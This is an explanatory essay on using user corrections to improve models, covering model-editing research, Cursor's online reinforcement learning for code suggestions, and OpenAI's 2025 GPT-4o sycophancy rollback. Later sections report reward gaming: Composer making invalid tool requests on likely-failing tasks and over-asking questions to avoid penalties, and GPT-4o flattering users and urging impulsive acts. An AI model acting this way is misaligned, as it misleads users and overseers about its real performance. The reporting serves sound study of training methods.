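Knowing the first wrong step saves the learner many attempts because it can get each step right before moving to the next, instead of trying every combination. Labeling a ticket takes only one step, so pointing to the mistake tells the learner no more than saying the label is wrong. Giving the right label tells it all it needs to classify that ticket.

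A reason can still help with other tickets. The correction from "billing" to "refund" fits rules about double charges, about March, and about requests for money back, but the employee's sentence supports the last of these. In Xu and colleagues' terms, each rule is a hypothesis, and the learner discards those that contradict the feedback.

The theory depends on assumptions that may not hold for a real model. The right rule must be among the candidates, the model must be able to tell which candidates the feedback contradicts, and the feedback must not systematically favour a wrong one. Xu and colleagues used a method based on the theory to play Battleship and Minesweeper, and it did better than a model that simply reasoned about the game's history and chose a move. They say it is still uncertain how well language models can propose plausible hypotheses from past observations.

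The memory can also store a reason as a general instruction, separate from the ticket that prompted it. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), a model saves guidance from written critiques in files. Before a new task, it reads the file names, opens the files that seem relevant and adds their contents to its prompt. The prompt for the cancellation ticket could then include the rule about money back even if a search for similar tickets missed the double-charge one. But the model might never open a badly named file, and an overly broad instruction would affect every ticket for which the model opens its file.

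Writing reasons also takes more effort than clicking. Shahriari and colleagues had participants review up to 100 video descriptions in half an hour, and those who answered yes or no were the fastest. Free-text feedback contained the most useful information for the first three quarters of the session, but in the last quarter its quality fell below that of marking or replacing the wrong words. A company would probably get better reasons if it asked for them only on a few important corrections.

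### How much feedback helps with a revision

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) directly measured what a fuller comment adds. The researchers took answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, and had a model insert an error into each, such as swapping cause and effect or replacing one software library with another. The same model also wrote three simulated user comments for each error. One explained how to fix the error, one named the problem, and one said only that something was wrong.

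A larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a smaller one, Qwen3-8B, then revised the answers. As a comparison, both also revised them without any comment. The table gives the share of revisions that fixed the inserted error, with the two weaker comments tested on a smaller sample:

| Comment | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "Something is wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Names the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
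| Explains the fix | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Telling the models only that something was wrong, which is the closest match to a rejection click, gave about a third of the benefit of a full explanation. It helped because the models could often find the error once they knew there was one. A "no" on a ticket might likewise prompt a model to reread it and notice the request for money back. The experiment only tested whether the models fixed the answer that the comment was about, so it doesn't show whether the comment would improve answers to other questions.

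Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used comments from 1,000 real conversations. The larger model resolved 89% of the problems with the user's comment and 70% without it, and the smaller one 53% and 26%. These figures are less reliable, because a model decided whether each problem had been resolved. Its decisions matched a human check well on the artificial errors, with a kappa of 0.81, but poorly on the real conversations, with a kappa of 0.24. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.)

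A company might not notice such gains if it relied on another model to compare the answers. The researchers took the cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better. On the artificial errors, it chose the fixed answer 54.6% of the time for the larger model's revisions and 80.9% for the smaller model's. On the real conversations, the figures were 34% and 54%, though the poor human agreement makes these uncertain too. In the remaining cases, Gemini called a tie or preferred the answer that still contained the error.

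The judge did worst with the larger model, whose abilities were close to the judge's own. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that a model has difficulty recognising a correction it could not have made. They also found that revisions made without feedback changed style more often, and that the judge favoured such changes.

The effect of stored corrections is easier to test on the ticket classifier because its answers come from a fixed list. The company can run the classifier with and without the corrections on a sample of tickets that employees labelled without seeing its proposals, and count how many labels are right each time. The sample should include tickets that resemble the corrected ones but belong under a different label, such as the question about the June bill, because a stored correction is most likely to cause errors on those.

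## Writing one correction into a model's weights

A stored correction works only while the software includes it in the prompt. Model editing is meant to make the correction permanent by changing the model's weights so that one chosen answer changes and the rest stay the same. Most researchers test it on facts. A typical edit makes a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris instead of Seattle, because a false fact shows clearly whether the edit had any effect.

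### An edit needs the right answer

*Editable Neural Networks* (2020) defines an edit to a classifier as successful if the desired label then has the highest probability. The software therefore needs a correction that gives the desired label, not just a rejection of the model's label.

Writing the rejection as a sentence doesn't solve the problem. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models with statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", then asked them to complete the sentence without the "not". After an edit with a method called MEMIT, Llama 3 gave the answer the edit had ruled out in 79% to 84% of cases on three datasets and in 44% on a fourth. The edit had trained the model to produce "English" after Darrieux's name, and the word "not" made little difference. An edit saying that a ticket is not about billing could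 likewise make "billing" more likely.

### How ROME changes a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which many other editing methods, including MEMIT, build on. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. ROME treats one grid of weights, W, in the feed-forward part of a middle layer as a store of facts. When the model processes a subject's name, the numbers that enter W are the key, k, and the numbers that come out, Wk, are the value, which carries what the model has learned about that subject.

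Meng and colleagues chose this location by experiment. They added noise to the subject's name in 1,000 factual sentences, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Then they restored the values the model had computed without the noise, at one token and one layer at a time. Restoring them at the last token of the name, in a middle layer, recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 points, mostly through the feed-forward part.

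To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It finds the key. The software runs the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle", reads the numbers entering W at the last token and averages them. The result is k*.
2. It computes the new value. Gradient descent searches for an output, v*, that makes the model answer "Paris". The loss also penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower. The weights stay the same during this step.
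3. It changes the weights so that the key k* produces the value v*:

new W = W + (v* − Wk*) × (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ ÷ ((C⁻¹k*) · k*)

The added grid is a rank-one matrix, meaning a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. C records how large the numbers in the keys usually are and how they vary together in a sample of Wikipedia text.

Multiplying the new W by k* gives exactly v*. For any other key, k′, the output moves in the same direction, scaled by

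s = ((C⁻¹k*) · k′) ÷ ((C⁻¹k*) · k*).

An edit therefore spreads through similarity, as the correction did in the linear classifier, but C changes how ROME measures similarity. Suppose that the Space Needle's key is (0.8, 0.6), another subject's key is (1, 0), and the first number is large for almost every subject. Without C, the other subject's output would move 0.8 times as far as the Space Needle's. Because the first number is usually large, C⁻¹ might divide it by 16, and s would fall to 0.05 ÷ 0.40 = 0.125. ROME's measure of similarity depends mainly on the features that distinguish a subject from others.

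### Three tests, and a comparison with fine-tuning

Researchers judge an edit by its reliability, generalisation and locality. Reliability means the model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit. Generalisation means it also gives the new answer to rewordings of that question. Locality means its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) uses the term editing scope for the set of inputs whose answers should change.

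The simplest way to write a correction into the weights is to fine-tune the model on that one example until it gives the new answer. Meng and colleagues compared this with ROME on 7,500 false facts, editing GPT-2 XL. They tested locality with questions about similar subjects for which the old answer was still right, such as other places in Seattle:

| Method | New answer to the original question | New answer to rewordings | Old answer for similar subjects |
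|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on how far each weight may move | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning on one example also changed the answers for many similar subjects. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, unrestricted fine-tuning preserved only 10.3% of those answers, compared with 78.9% for ROME. Fine-tuning with a limit on how much the weights could change failed on about half of the rewordings.

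These scores overstate how well the edits work, because an edit counts as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if the model would output something else. ROME also changes a fact in only one direction. After an edit that places the Space Needle in another city, the model may still name it when asked for a landmark in Seattle.

Other methods leave the original weights unchanged. *Transformer-Patcher* (2023) adds one neuron, a small computing unit with its own weights, for each mistake. *Aging with GRACE* (2022) keeps corrections in a separate store of keys and values inside the model and uses one only when a new input is close to its key. The store resembles a memory that adds corrections to the prompt, but it holds numbers instead of text. In a small test with artificial data, GRACE corrected a cluster of points whose labels had been reversed and barely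 affected the others, whereas fine-tuning on the same errors broke the classifier.

### When the model has to answer by itself

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether edits fix mistakes that models really make. They built a collection called QAEdit from 19,249 questions and answers in three public question-answering datasets. They applied six editing methods to the questions that each model had answered wrongly, making each edit on a fresh copy of the model. The models were Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, though one method did not work with Llama 3.

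By the usual tests, a refined version of ROME succeeded on 95.5% of the edits to Llama-2-7b-chat and on 74.4% of the rewordings. When the model had to write its answers by itself, these figures fell to 58.5% and 41.1%. The six methods averaged 38.5% on the original questions. A form of fine-tuning scored 61.1% on those questions, slightly better than ROME, and 56.0% on the rewordings, which was clearly better. With Llama 3, however, ROME did better on the original questions.

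The researchers traced the drop by making the test more realistic one step at a time, using 3,000 of the questions and Llama 3. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it:

| Change to the test | ROME's score |
|---|---|
| None (the usual test) | 98.5% |
| The prompt includes task instructions | 93.0% |
| The model continues from its own words | 85.1% |
| The answer must be right as a whole | 78.3% |
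| The model decides when to stop | 55.6% |

The usual test gives away part of the answer. If the right answer is "Horacio Coppola", the software supplies the beginning of the name before it checks the rest, even if the model would have begun with a different name. The software also cuts off the output at the length of the right answer, which hides what the model would have written next. For example, one edited model answered "April 1st" and then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". The test also gives partial credit when only some of the tokens are right.

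Much of this drop wouldn't affect a ticket classifier whose labels are single digits, because a single token can't be partly right and the software can ignore whatever follows it. Results on CounterFact, the collection of false facts that Meng and colleagues built, support this. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found that 98% of CounterFact's new answers are a single token for Llama 3. In Yang and colleagues' realistic test, ROME succeeded on 87.7% of the CounterFact edits to Llama 3, compared with 69.1% on QAEdit. Short answers make an edit more reliable on the original question, but they don't make it generalise, since ROME got only 49.1% of the CounterFact rewordings right.

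GRACE did much worse than ROME. On QAEdit with Llama 3, its score fell from 99.9% in the usual test to 1.8% in the realistic one. Just adding task instructions to the prompt reduced it to 41.2% in the step-by-step comparison, presumably because the altered prompts were no longer close enough to the stored keys. Even if a ticket classifier uses the same instructions every time, the wording of the tickets will vary.

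### Whether implied facts change too

Researchers call the further consequences of an edit ripple effects. Some are desirable. For example, if an edit changes who a country's president is, the first lady should usually change as well. Other ripple effects alter facts that should have stayed the same.

In *ChainEdit* (2025), Dong, Shen and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MEMIT and found that 99.8% of the edits succeeded but only 18.6% of the implied facts changed. They then worked out the implied facts and edited those too. Their software finds rules such as "a father's spouse is the mother" in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asks the model whether each rule generally holds. If an edit gives Alice a new father, Carol, the software asks the model who Carol's spouse is and makes that person Alice's mother. With this method, 58.7% of the implied facts changed, but the success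 rate of the original edits fell to 90.0%. Using a version of MEMIT that better handles several edits to the same subject raised that rate to 98.2%.

A rule doesn't always determine what should change. If an edit makes two people siblings, they should have the same father, but the edit doesn't show whose father was wrong. The correction on the double-charge ticket is similarly ambiguous, because more than one rule fits it.

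*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of ripple in GPT-J. On average across five methods, 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed did, but the edits also disturbed 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. The 62.5% is much higher than Dong and colleagues' 18.6%, but the two studies used different models and different selections of related facts. Huang and colleagues' own method plans the changes to neighbouring facts together and cancels an edit if the planned changes no longer produce the intended answers. They report that it improves both results by at least 7%.

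An edit can also damage facts on entirely different subjects. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, tried to predict this damage from the similarity between the numbers a model computes for two facts in one middle layer. They compared this similarity with how much an edit to one fact changed the model's output for the other. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the pairs fell in the same order on both measures, was between 0.70 and 0.92 across three models and five editing methods. For similarity between gradients, the measure in Ren's version of the update formula, it was only 0.31 to 0.69. The researchers chose pairs of facts to cover a wide range of effects, which tends to raise correlations. Still, a company could use such a measure to choose which tickets to recheck after an edit.

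An edit may fail to carry over to another question about the same fact. Liu and colleagues asked edited models whether a statement of the new fact was true or false. When they used MEMIT to edit Qwen2.5, 93.4% of the edits in one dataset succeeded on the original question, but only 37.3% of the true-or-false answers were right. Similarly, if a company edited its classifier to choose "refund request" from ten labels for a ticket, the model might still answer "no" when asked whether that ticket is a refund request.

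### A thousand corrections

A classifier can need many edits. The one in *Aging with GRACE* sorts US Supreme Court cases. It was right on 99% of cases from the period its training data covered, but on only 55% of 931 later cases, which leaves about 420 mistakes to correct.

Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another in the same model and then tested it on all 1,000 questions. These are the results for Llama-2-7b-chat when it had to write its own answers:

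| Method | Right after a single edit | Right after 1,000 edits | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 61.1% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| MEND | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROME | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GRACE | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100.0% |
| WISE | 21.6% | 19.5% | 18.4% |

MEND uses a second network to turn each correction into a weight change, and WISE stores edits in an added memory. The single edits were tested on a larger set of questions. ROME and MEMIT left the model almost useless. Fine-tuning kept about half the corrections but destroyed most of the answers to unrelated questions. GRACE preserved those answers but hardly corrected anything.

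New edits damage earlier ones. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to edit Llama 3 in five batches of 20 questions, the first batch worked well initially but got much worse as later batches were added. MEMIT did best when it made all its edits at once, so a company could keep an untouched copy of its model and apply the full list of corrections to it whenever the list grows. But no method they tried in batches reached 30% on 1,000 edits to Llama 3.

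Protecting earlier edits seems to help. Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 and had the software treat earlier edits as knowledge to preserve. After editing with MEMIT, Llama 3 gave the new answer for between 77.5% and 98.2% of the edits, depending on the dataset. The highest figure comes from a version of CounterFact, where most answers are a single token, so longer answers might not survive as well. When the researchers added "not" to the questions in that dataset, which made the new answer wrong, the edited model still gave it 69.4% of the time.

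In *REPAIR*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) store edits in several copies of one layer and send each input either to one of the copies or to the original. Their method regularly checks which edits have failed, deletes the copy with the highest error rate and trains a new one on the failed examples. They tested up to 1,000 edits and report 10% to 30% better accuracy than earlier methods. For a ticket classifier, the checks would need reliable labels, because an edit based on a wrong correction passes when the model repeats the wrong label.

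### From facts to labels

An edit to a fact about the Space Needle should affect only questions about the Space Needle, and ROME can find the key at the end of that name. The double-charge ticket has no comparable subject. Its correction should also apply to the cancellation ticket, but not to the question about the June bill. An unlimited number of texts belong under "refund", and many of them share no name or phrase.

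The definitions that researchers use for facts therefore become far more demanding. *Transformer-Patcher* counts two inputs as equivalent if they have the same right answer. For a question about one fact, the equivalent inputs are mainly rewordings, but for the double-charge ticket they are all the other refund requests. To pass the tests for generalisation and locality, a method would have to get every refund request right after one correction without causing errors on any other ticket, and the correction doesn't contain enough information for that.

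Editing image classifiers raises the same difficulty. *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (2024) reports tests of edits that each used a single misclassified image. Most methods corrected that image almost every time, but they had trouble correcting related images without changing the predictions for others. Changing fewer weights helped preserve those other predictions but made the correction generalise less. ROME, a method designed for language models, generalised poorly.

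*Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) presents a method that edits a concept instead of a label. If a classifier fails on cars with wooden wheels, the method makes it treat any wooden wheel like an ordinary one, which also helps it recognise scooters and trucks with wooden wheels. But a person first has to recognise that the wheels caused the mistake. In the ticket example, someone would have to identify the request for money back as the feature that matters, and a click on "refund" doesn't record that.

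*One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (Qiu, Hakso and colleagues, 2026) describes SoftEdit, a method for tickets that have more than one reasonable label. It replaces the single right answer with several answers and a probability for each. For the customer whose app crashed during a payment and who now sees two charges, the target might be 60% "billing" and 40% "technical fault". SoftEdit changes only the final layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into scores for tokens. It stores the change separately and applies it when a similar question arrives.

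Qiu and colleagues also show that very similar questions can need quite different answers, so SoftEdit trains each change on extra prompts in which one answer is clearly right. They report that SoftEdit outperforms existing editors on three language models and three models that also process images. But the probabilities have to come from several people's answers, which one click can't provide.

Model editing fits the ticket classifier best when a mistake depends on a fact about one named thing. Suppose the company sells a payment plan called PayFlex, and the classifier files questions about it under "technical fault" because the model treats PayFlex as an app. An edit could change that fact in the weights, but the label would still have to change as a ripple effect, and Dong and colleagues found that most implied facts did not change. Adding a sentence about PayFlex to the classifier's instructions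 would be easier, and the company could delete it if it caused new mistakes.

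## Cursor Tab: accept and reject clicks by the million

Model editing tries to make a lasting change from one correction. Cursor, which makes a code editor, also changes a model's weights, but it uses an enormous number of clicks that each have a tiny effect.

Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Cursor's Tab model predicts their next edit. The editor may show this prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key or ignores by continuing to type. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), the model handled over 400 million requests a day in September 2025.

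### Whether to show a suggestion

Cursor Tab's model has to choose between showing a suggestion and showing nothing, which is a classification with two labels. Predicting the edit itself is different, because a programmer could make almost any edit next and the model can't pick one from a fixed list. Accepting a suggestion confirms the choice to show it. A rejection counts against that choice but doesn't reveal which edit the programmer wanted. When the model shows nothing, Cursor never finds out whether the programmer would have accepted a suggestion.

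Most rejections aren't deliberate clicks either. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce Cursor's method in another editor. In that version, a suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer makes a different edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if they were only pausing to think.

de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024), in *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion*, give two overlapping reasons for a rejection: the suggestion was bad, or the programmer didn't want one at that moment. They add that a rejected suggestion can still help, for example by reminding someone of a function's name even though the rest is wrong.

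Whether a programmer accepts a suggestion depends heavily on what they are doing when it appears. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used recordings from 21 programmers who had noted afterwards what they were doing at each suggestion. A model that predicted acceptance from the code and the suggestion was right 61.9% of the time, and 83.6% with the programmers' notes. A rejected code suggestion is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than a "no" from an employee whose job is to check a ticket's label.

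### A reward with a threshold at 25%

Jain explains the training with a simplified reward. The model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 0.25:

| Chance of acceptance | Calculation | Expected reward for showing the suggestion |
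|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.075 − 0.225 | −0.15 |
| 25% | 0.1875 − 0.1875 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.45 − 0.10 | +0.35 |

In general, if the model gets a reward of A for an accepted suggestion and a penalty of B for a rejected one, it does best to show a suggestion only when the probability of acceptance is above B ÷ (A + B). With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, that threshold would be zero, and the model would do best by interrupting the programmer at every opportunity.

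Cursor chose 25% only as an illustration, but Mozannar and colleagues show how a threshold could follow from the programmer's time:

threshold = (time to check the suggestion + time spent waiting for it) ÷ (time to write the code after a rejection − time to edit it after an acceptance)

If checking takes 2 seconds, writing the code takes 10, editing an accepted suggestion takes 2, and there is no wait, the threshold is 2 ÷ (10 − 2), or 25%. In practice, these times are hard to predict. The researchers' best model explained only 13% of the variation in checking time, so they estimated the chance of acceptance instead.

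Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code and showing more suggestions there.

### How the clicks change the weights

Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability, and here the policy is the Tab model. The formula is

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) × R(s, a)].

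The model's weights are θ, the state of the programmer's code is s, and the action a is either to show a particular suggestion or to show nothing. The model takes that action with probability π(a | s, θ) and receives the reward R(s, a). J is the average reward, ∇ stands for the slopes with respect to all the weights, and E means an average over many states and the model's actions in them.

For each action, the software calculates which changes to the weights would make that action more likely. It multiplies these changes by the reward and averages the results. An accepted suggestion produces 0.75 times the step that a correction produces in the ticket example, with the suggestion as the target. A rejected suggestion produces 0.25 times the reverse step, which moves probability from that suggestion to other suggestions and to showing nothing. Under the simplified reward, a request for which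 the model shows nothing has no effect.

The model also has to vary its behaviour at random, like the Banditron, because it gets no feedback on actions it never takes.

One response gives a very noisy estimate of this average. Suppose that in a certain kind of situation the model shows a suggestion half the time, and programmers accept 30% of those suggestions. That is above the threshold, so the model should show them more often. Let z be the score for showing a suggestion minus the score for showing nothing. With two equally likely options, the slope of log π for showing is 0.5, and one request gives one of these estimates:

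| What happens | How often | Estimated slope for z |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer accepts | 15% | 0.75 × 0.5 = +0.375 |
| The programmer rejects | 35% | −0.25 × 0.5 = −0.125 |
| The model shows nothing | 50% | 0 |

The average is +0.0125, which correctly favours showing more suggestions. But seven out of ten responses favour showing fewer, and the standard deviation of a single estimate is 0.16, about 13 times the average. For one number in one kind of situation, the software would need around 680 requests to reduce the typical error to half the average.

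Some training methods reduce the noise by comparing several answers to the same input. RLinf couldn't use such a method because each request produces only one suggestion and one user response.

### Why old clicks go stale

The formula averages over the current model's actions, but after an update, the stored clicks are responses to the previous model's suggestions.

Suppose the model can suggest edit A, which programmers accept 20% of the time, or edit B, which they accept 40% of the time. The old model picked A for 80% of its suggestions, and the new model picks B for 80%. The average reward for a suggestion is

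old model: 0.8 × (−0.05) + 0.2 × 0.15 = −0.01

new model: 0.2 × (−0.05) + 0.8 × 0.15 = +0.11

Treating the old clicks as responses to the new model would train that model to show fewer suggestions, even though its suggestions had become worth showing. Each old click is still accurate for the suggestion it was about, but the mix of suggestions is out of date. The software could correct the mix by counting each old click on B as four clicks and each old click on A as a quarter of a click. That would make the estimate noisier, because the rarest clicks would get the most weight.

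Cursor collects new clicks instead. Jain reports that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of the model and gather the data for the next step. If the 400 million daily requests were spread evenly, Cursor would receive 25 to 33 million in that time, so a single programmer's click has very little influence on an update.

Unlike an accept or reject click, a correction on a support ticket stays valid when the model changes. "Refund" is the right label for the double-charge ticket whichever version of the classifier proposed "billing", so the company can train on that correction until it changes its filing rules.

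### Fewer suggestions, but not more accepted ones

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and rejected fewer. For example, if the old accept rate was 30%, rejections fell from 70 to 49 for every 100 suggestions the old model would have made.

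These are Cursor's own figures, and Jain doesn't say how many users they cover. RLinf's attempt can't confirm them, because it replaced the users with a language model that scored each suggestion from 0 to 10.

An accepted suggestion isn't necessarily correct either. de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026), in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, note that programmers often accept code and put off checking it. Acceptance is closely related to how productive programmers feel, but the researchers also cite an experiment in which experienced developers using early-2025 AI tools thought they were about 20% faster but were about 20% slower.

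Training for acceptance can also favour suggestions that are too short. The first line of a suggestion is more likely to be right than the whole of it, so a model can raise its accept rate by offering code in small pieces. Mozannar and colleagues tested this with a model that predicted acceptance. They took correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut them off at every possible point, and used the model to score how likely programmers were to accept each version. When the prompt already contained at least one line of the solution, the highest-scoring version ended within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it was a single token. The acceptance model had been trained only on Copilot's suggestions, which may have been short.

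GitHub, which makes the coding assistant Copilot, encountered the same problem. GitHub's *The road to better completions* acknowledges that focusing on the accept rate could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. The company now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the code. An early version of its reinforcement learning had the opposite problem and produced long suggestions padded with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

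### Filters that leave the model unchanged

A company can use the same clicks to train a second, smaller model that predicts whether the programmer will accept a suggestion. The company can then hide suggestions with a low score without changing the model that writes the code.

Jain describes such a filter, which an outside programmer found in 2022 by examining Copilot's software. It combined 11 facts, including the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, into one score. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Jain guesses that the score predicted acceptance, but GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* confirms that Copilot filters suggestions based on the programmer's context and habits. GitHub credits a later version of the filter with a 6% relative increase in the accept rate.

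A filter only has to predict whether the programmer will accept a suggestion, so a yes or no is a complete label and the filter can learn by ordinary classification. Mozannar and colleagues trained one on the responses of 535 programmers to about 169,000 Copilot suggestions. On past data, it could have hidden 25% of the suggestions, 95% of which programmers had rejected.

But a filter can't improve the suggestions themselves, and it yields no labels for the ones it hides, because users can't respond to suggestions they never see. JetBrains, another maker of code editors, has to switch its filters off to collect unbiased training data. In live tests with 157 to 278 users per programming language, de Moor and colleagues found that these filters raised the accept rate by 33% to 48%. The share of code that came from accepted suggestions fell by 10% to 14%, though these falls weren't statistically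 significant. A company that looked only at the accept rate could hide useful suggestions and think its product had improved.

Cursor wanted to avoid generating bad suggestions in the first place. A policy gradient trains the model that writes the code to also decide when to show nothing, so it can base that decision on everything it has learned about code.

### Training on the code that programmers keep

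After rejecting a suggestion, a programmer usually writes the right code. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses that code as a correction. The software records the text on either side of the cursor when the model makes a suggestion. Once the programmer moves on, it extracts whatever is now between those two pieces of text. A language model trims the result to the length of a reasonable suggestion, further checks remove faulty examples, and the rest become training targets.

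The researchers tested this at Tencent Cloud with 50,000 examples. Over five months, the accept rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. For users outside the company, it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%. They didn't compare their method with training on accept and reject clicks, so the results don't show which is better. They acknowledge that the final code may be a quick workaround.

The support department could collect corrections in a similar way. If an employee approves "billing" but the billing team later passes the ticket to the refund team, "refund" is better evidence of the correct label than the click, and nobody has to do extra work to provide it.

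### How Composer gamed its reward

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor extended its approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, tests the new version and releases it if it hasn't become noticeably worse. The cycle takes about five hours. Even with fresh data, the researchers found the training signal so noisy that they needed large batches to make progress.

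The researchers compared versions of Composer 1.5 in a live test. Its edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. These measures are more informative than a click on "accept" because users have had time to find problems. But users also keep code with bugs they haven't found, and the researchers give no margins of error for these small changes.

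Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the model made an invalid request to use a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it then received no negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

Part of the reward also depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer lost no reward for code it didn't write. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is sometimes right, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking and start editing. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

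Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with real users than in simulated tasks, because people who need working code will object. But users object only to faults they notice, and in chat systems they may even reward flattery. Replacing users' responses with automatic checks doesn't solve the problem either. Cursor trained a later version, Composer 2.5, on many artificial tasks in which software tests provided the reward, and again found that the model gamed the reward in unexpected ways.

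The ticket classifier could develop the same fault as Composer. If the training software discarded every answer that wasn't one of the ten labels, the classifier could avoid penalties by giving invalid answers on the hardest tickets.

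## Thumbs up and thumbs down in chat systems

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice may never learn whether the advice was good, whereas a programmer who accepts faulty code usually finds out when it fails. A thumbs up may therefore only mean that the user liked reading the advice. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on such clicks to the training of a ChatGPT model, and withdrew the new version within days.

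### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update to its model GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users by flattering them, but also by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. By Sunday, the company could see the problem, and that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

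OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, with reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes involving memory and fresher data.

OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company calls this an early assessment and says each change had looked beneficial by itself, so the episode doesn't show what the thumbs ratings would have done alone.

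An invented example shows how two changes can tip the balance together when neither would do so alone. A user describes a risky business plan, and the model can write a frank answer or a flattering one. The primary reward gives the frank answer 0.80 and the flattering one 0.60, a lead of 0.20. The thumbs signal gives them 0.50 and 0.80. If the thumbs get 30% of the weight, the frank answer's lead shrinks to

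0.70 × 0.20 − 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.05.

Now suppose another change in the same update favours the flattering answer by 0.10. Without the thumbs, the frank answer would still lead by 0.10. With both changes, the flattering answer leads by 0.05, so training makes that answer more likely.

Before the release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares the responses of users given the new version with those of users given the old one, and people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, though they worried more about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' response and released the model, a decision it later described as wrong.

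The A/B test was a weak check on this fault because it measured thumbs, among other things. A model trained by its reward to collect thumbs up will score better on a test that counts them.

OpenAI says it will now let problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even when the test figures look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give testers' impressions more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In a shorter account a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI doesn't say in either account that it will stop training on thumbs ratings.

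### Giving hearts more weight

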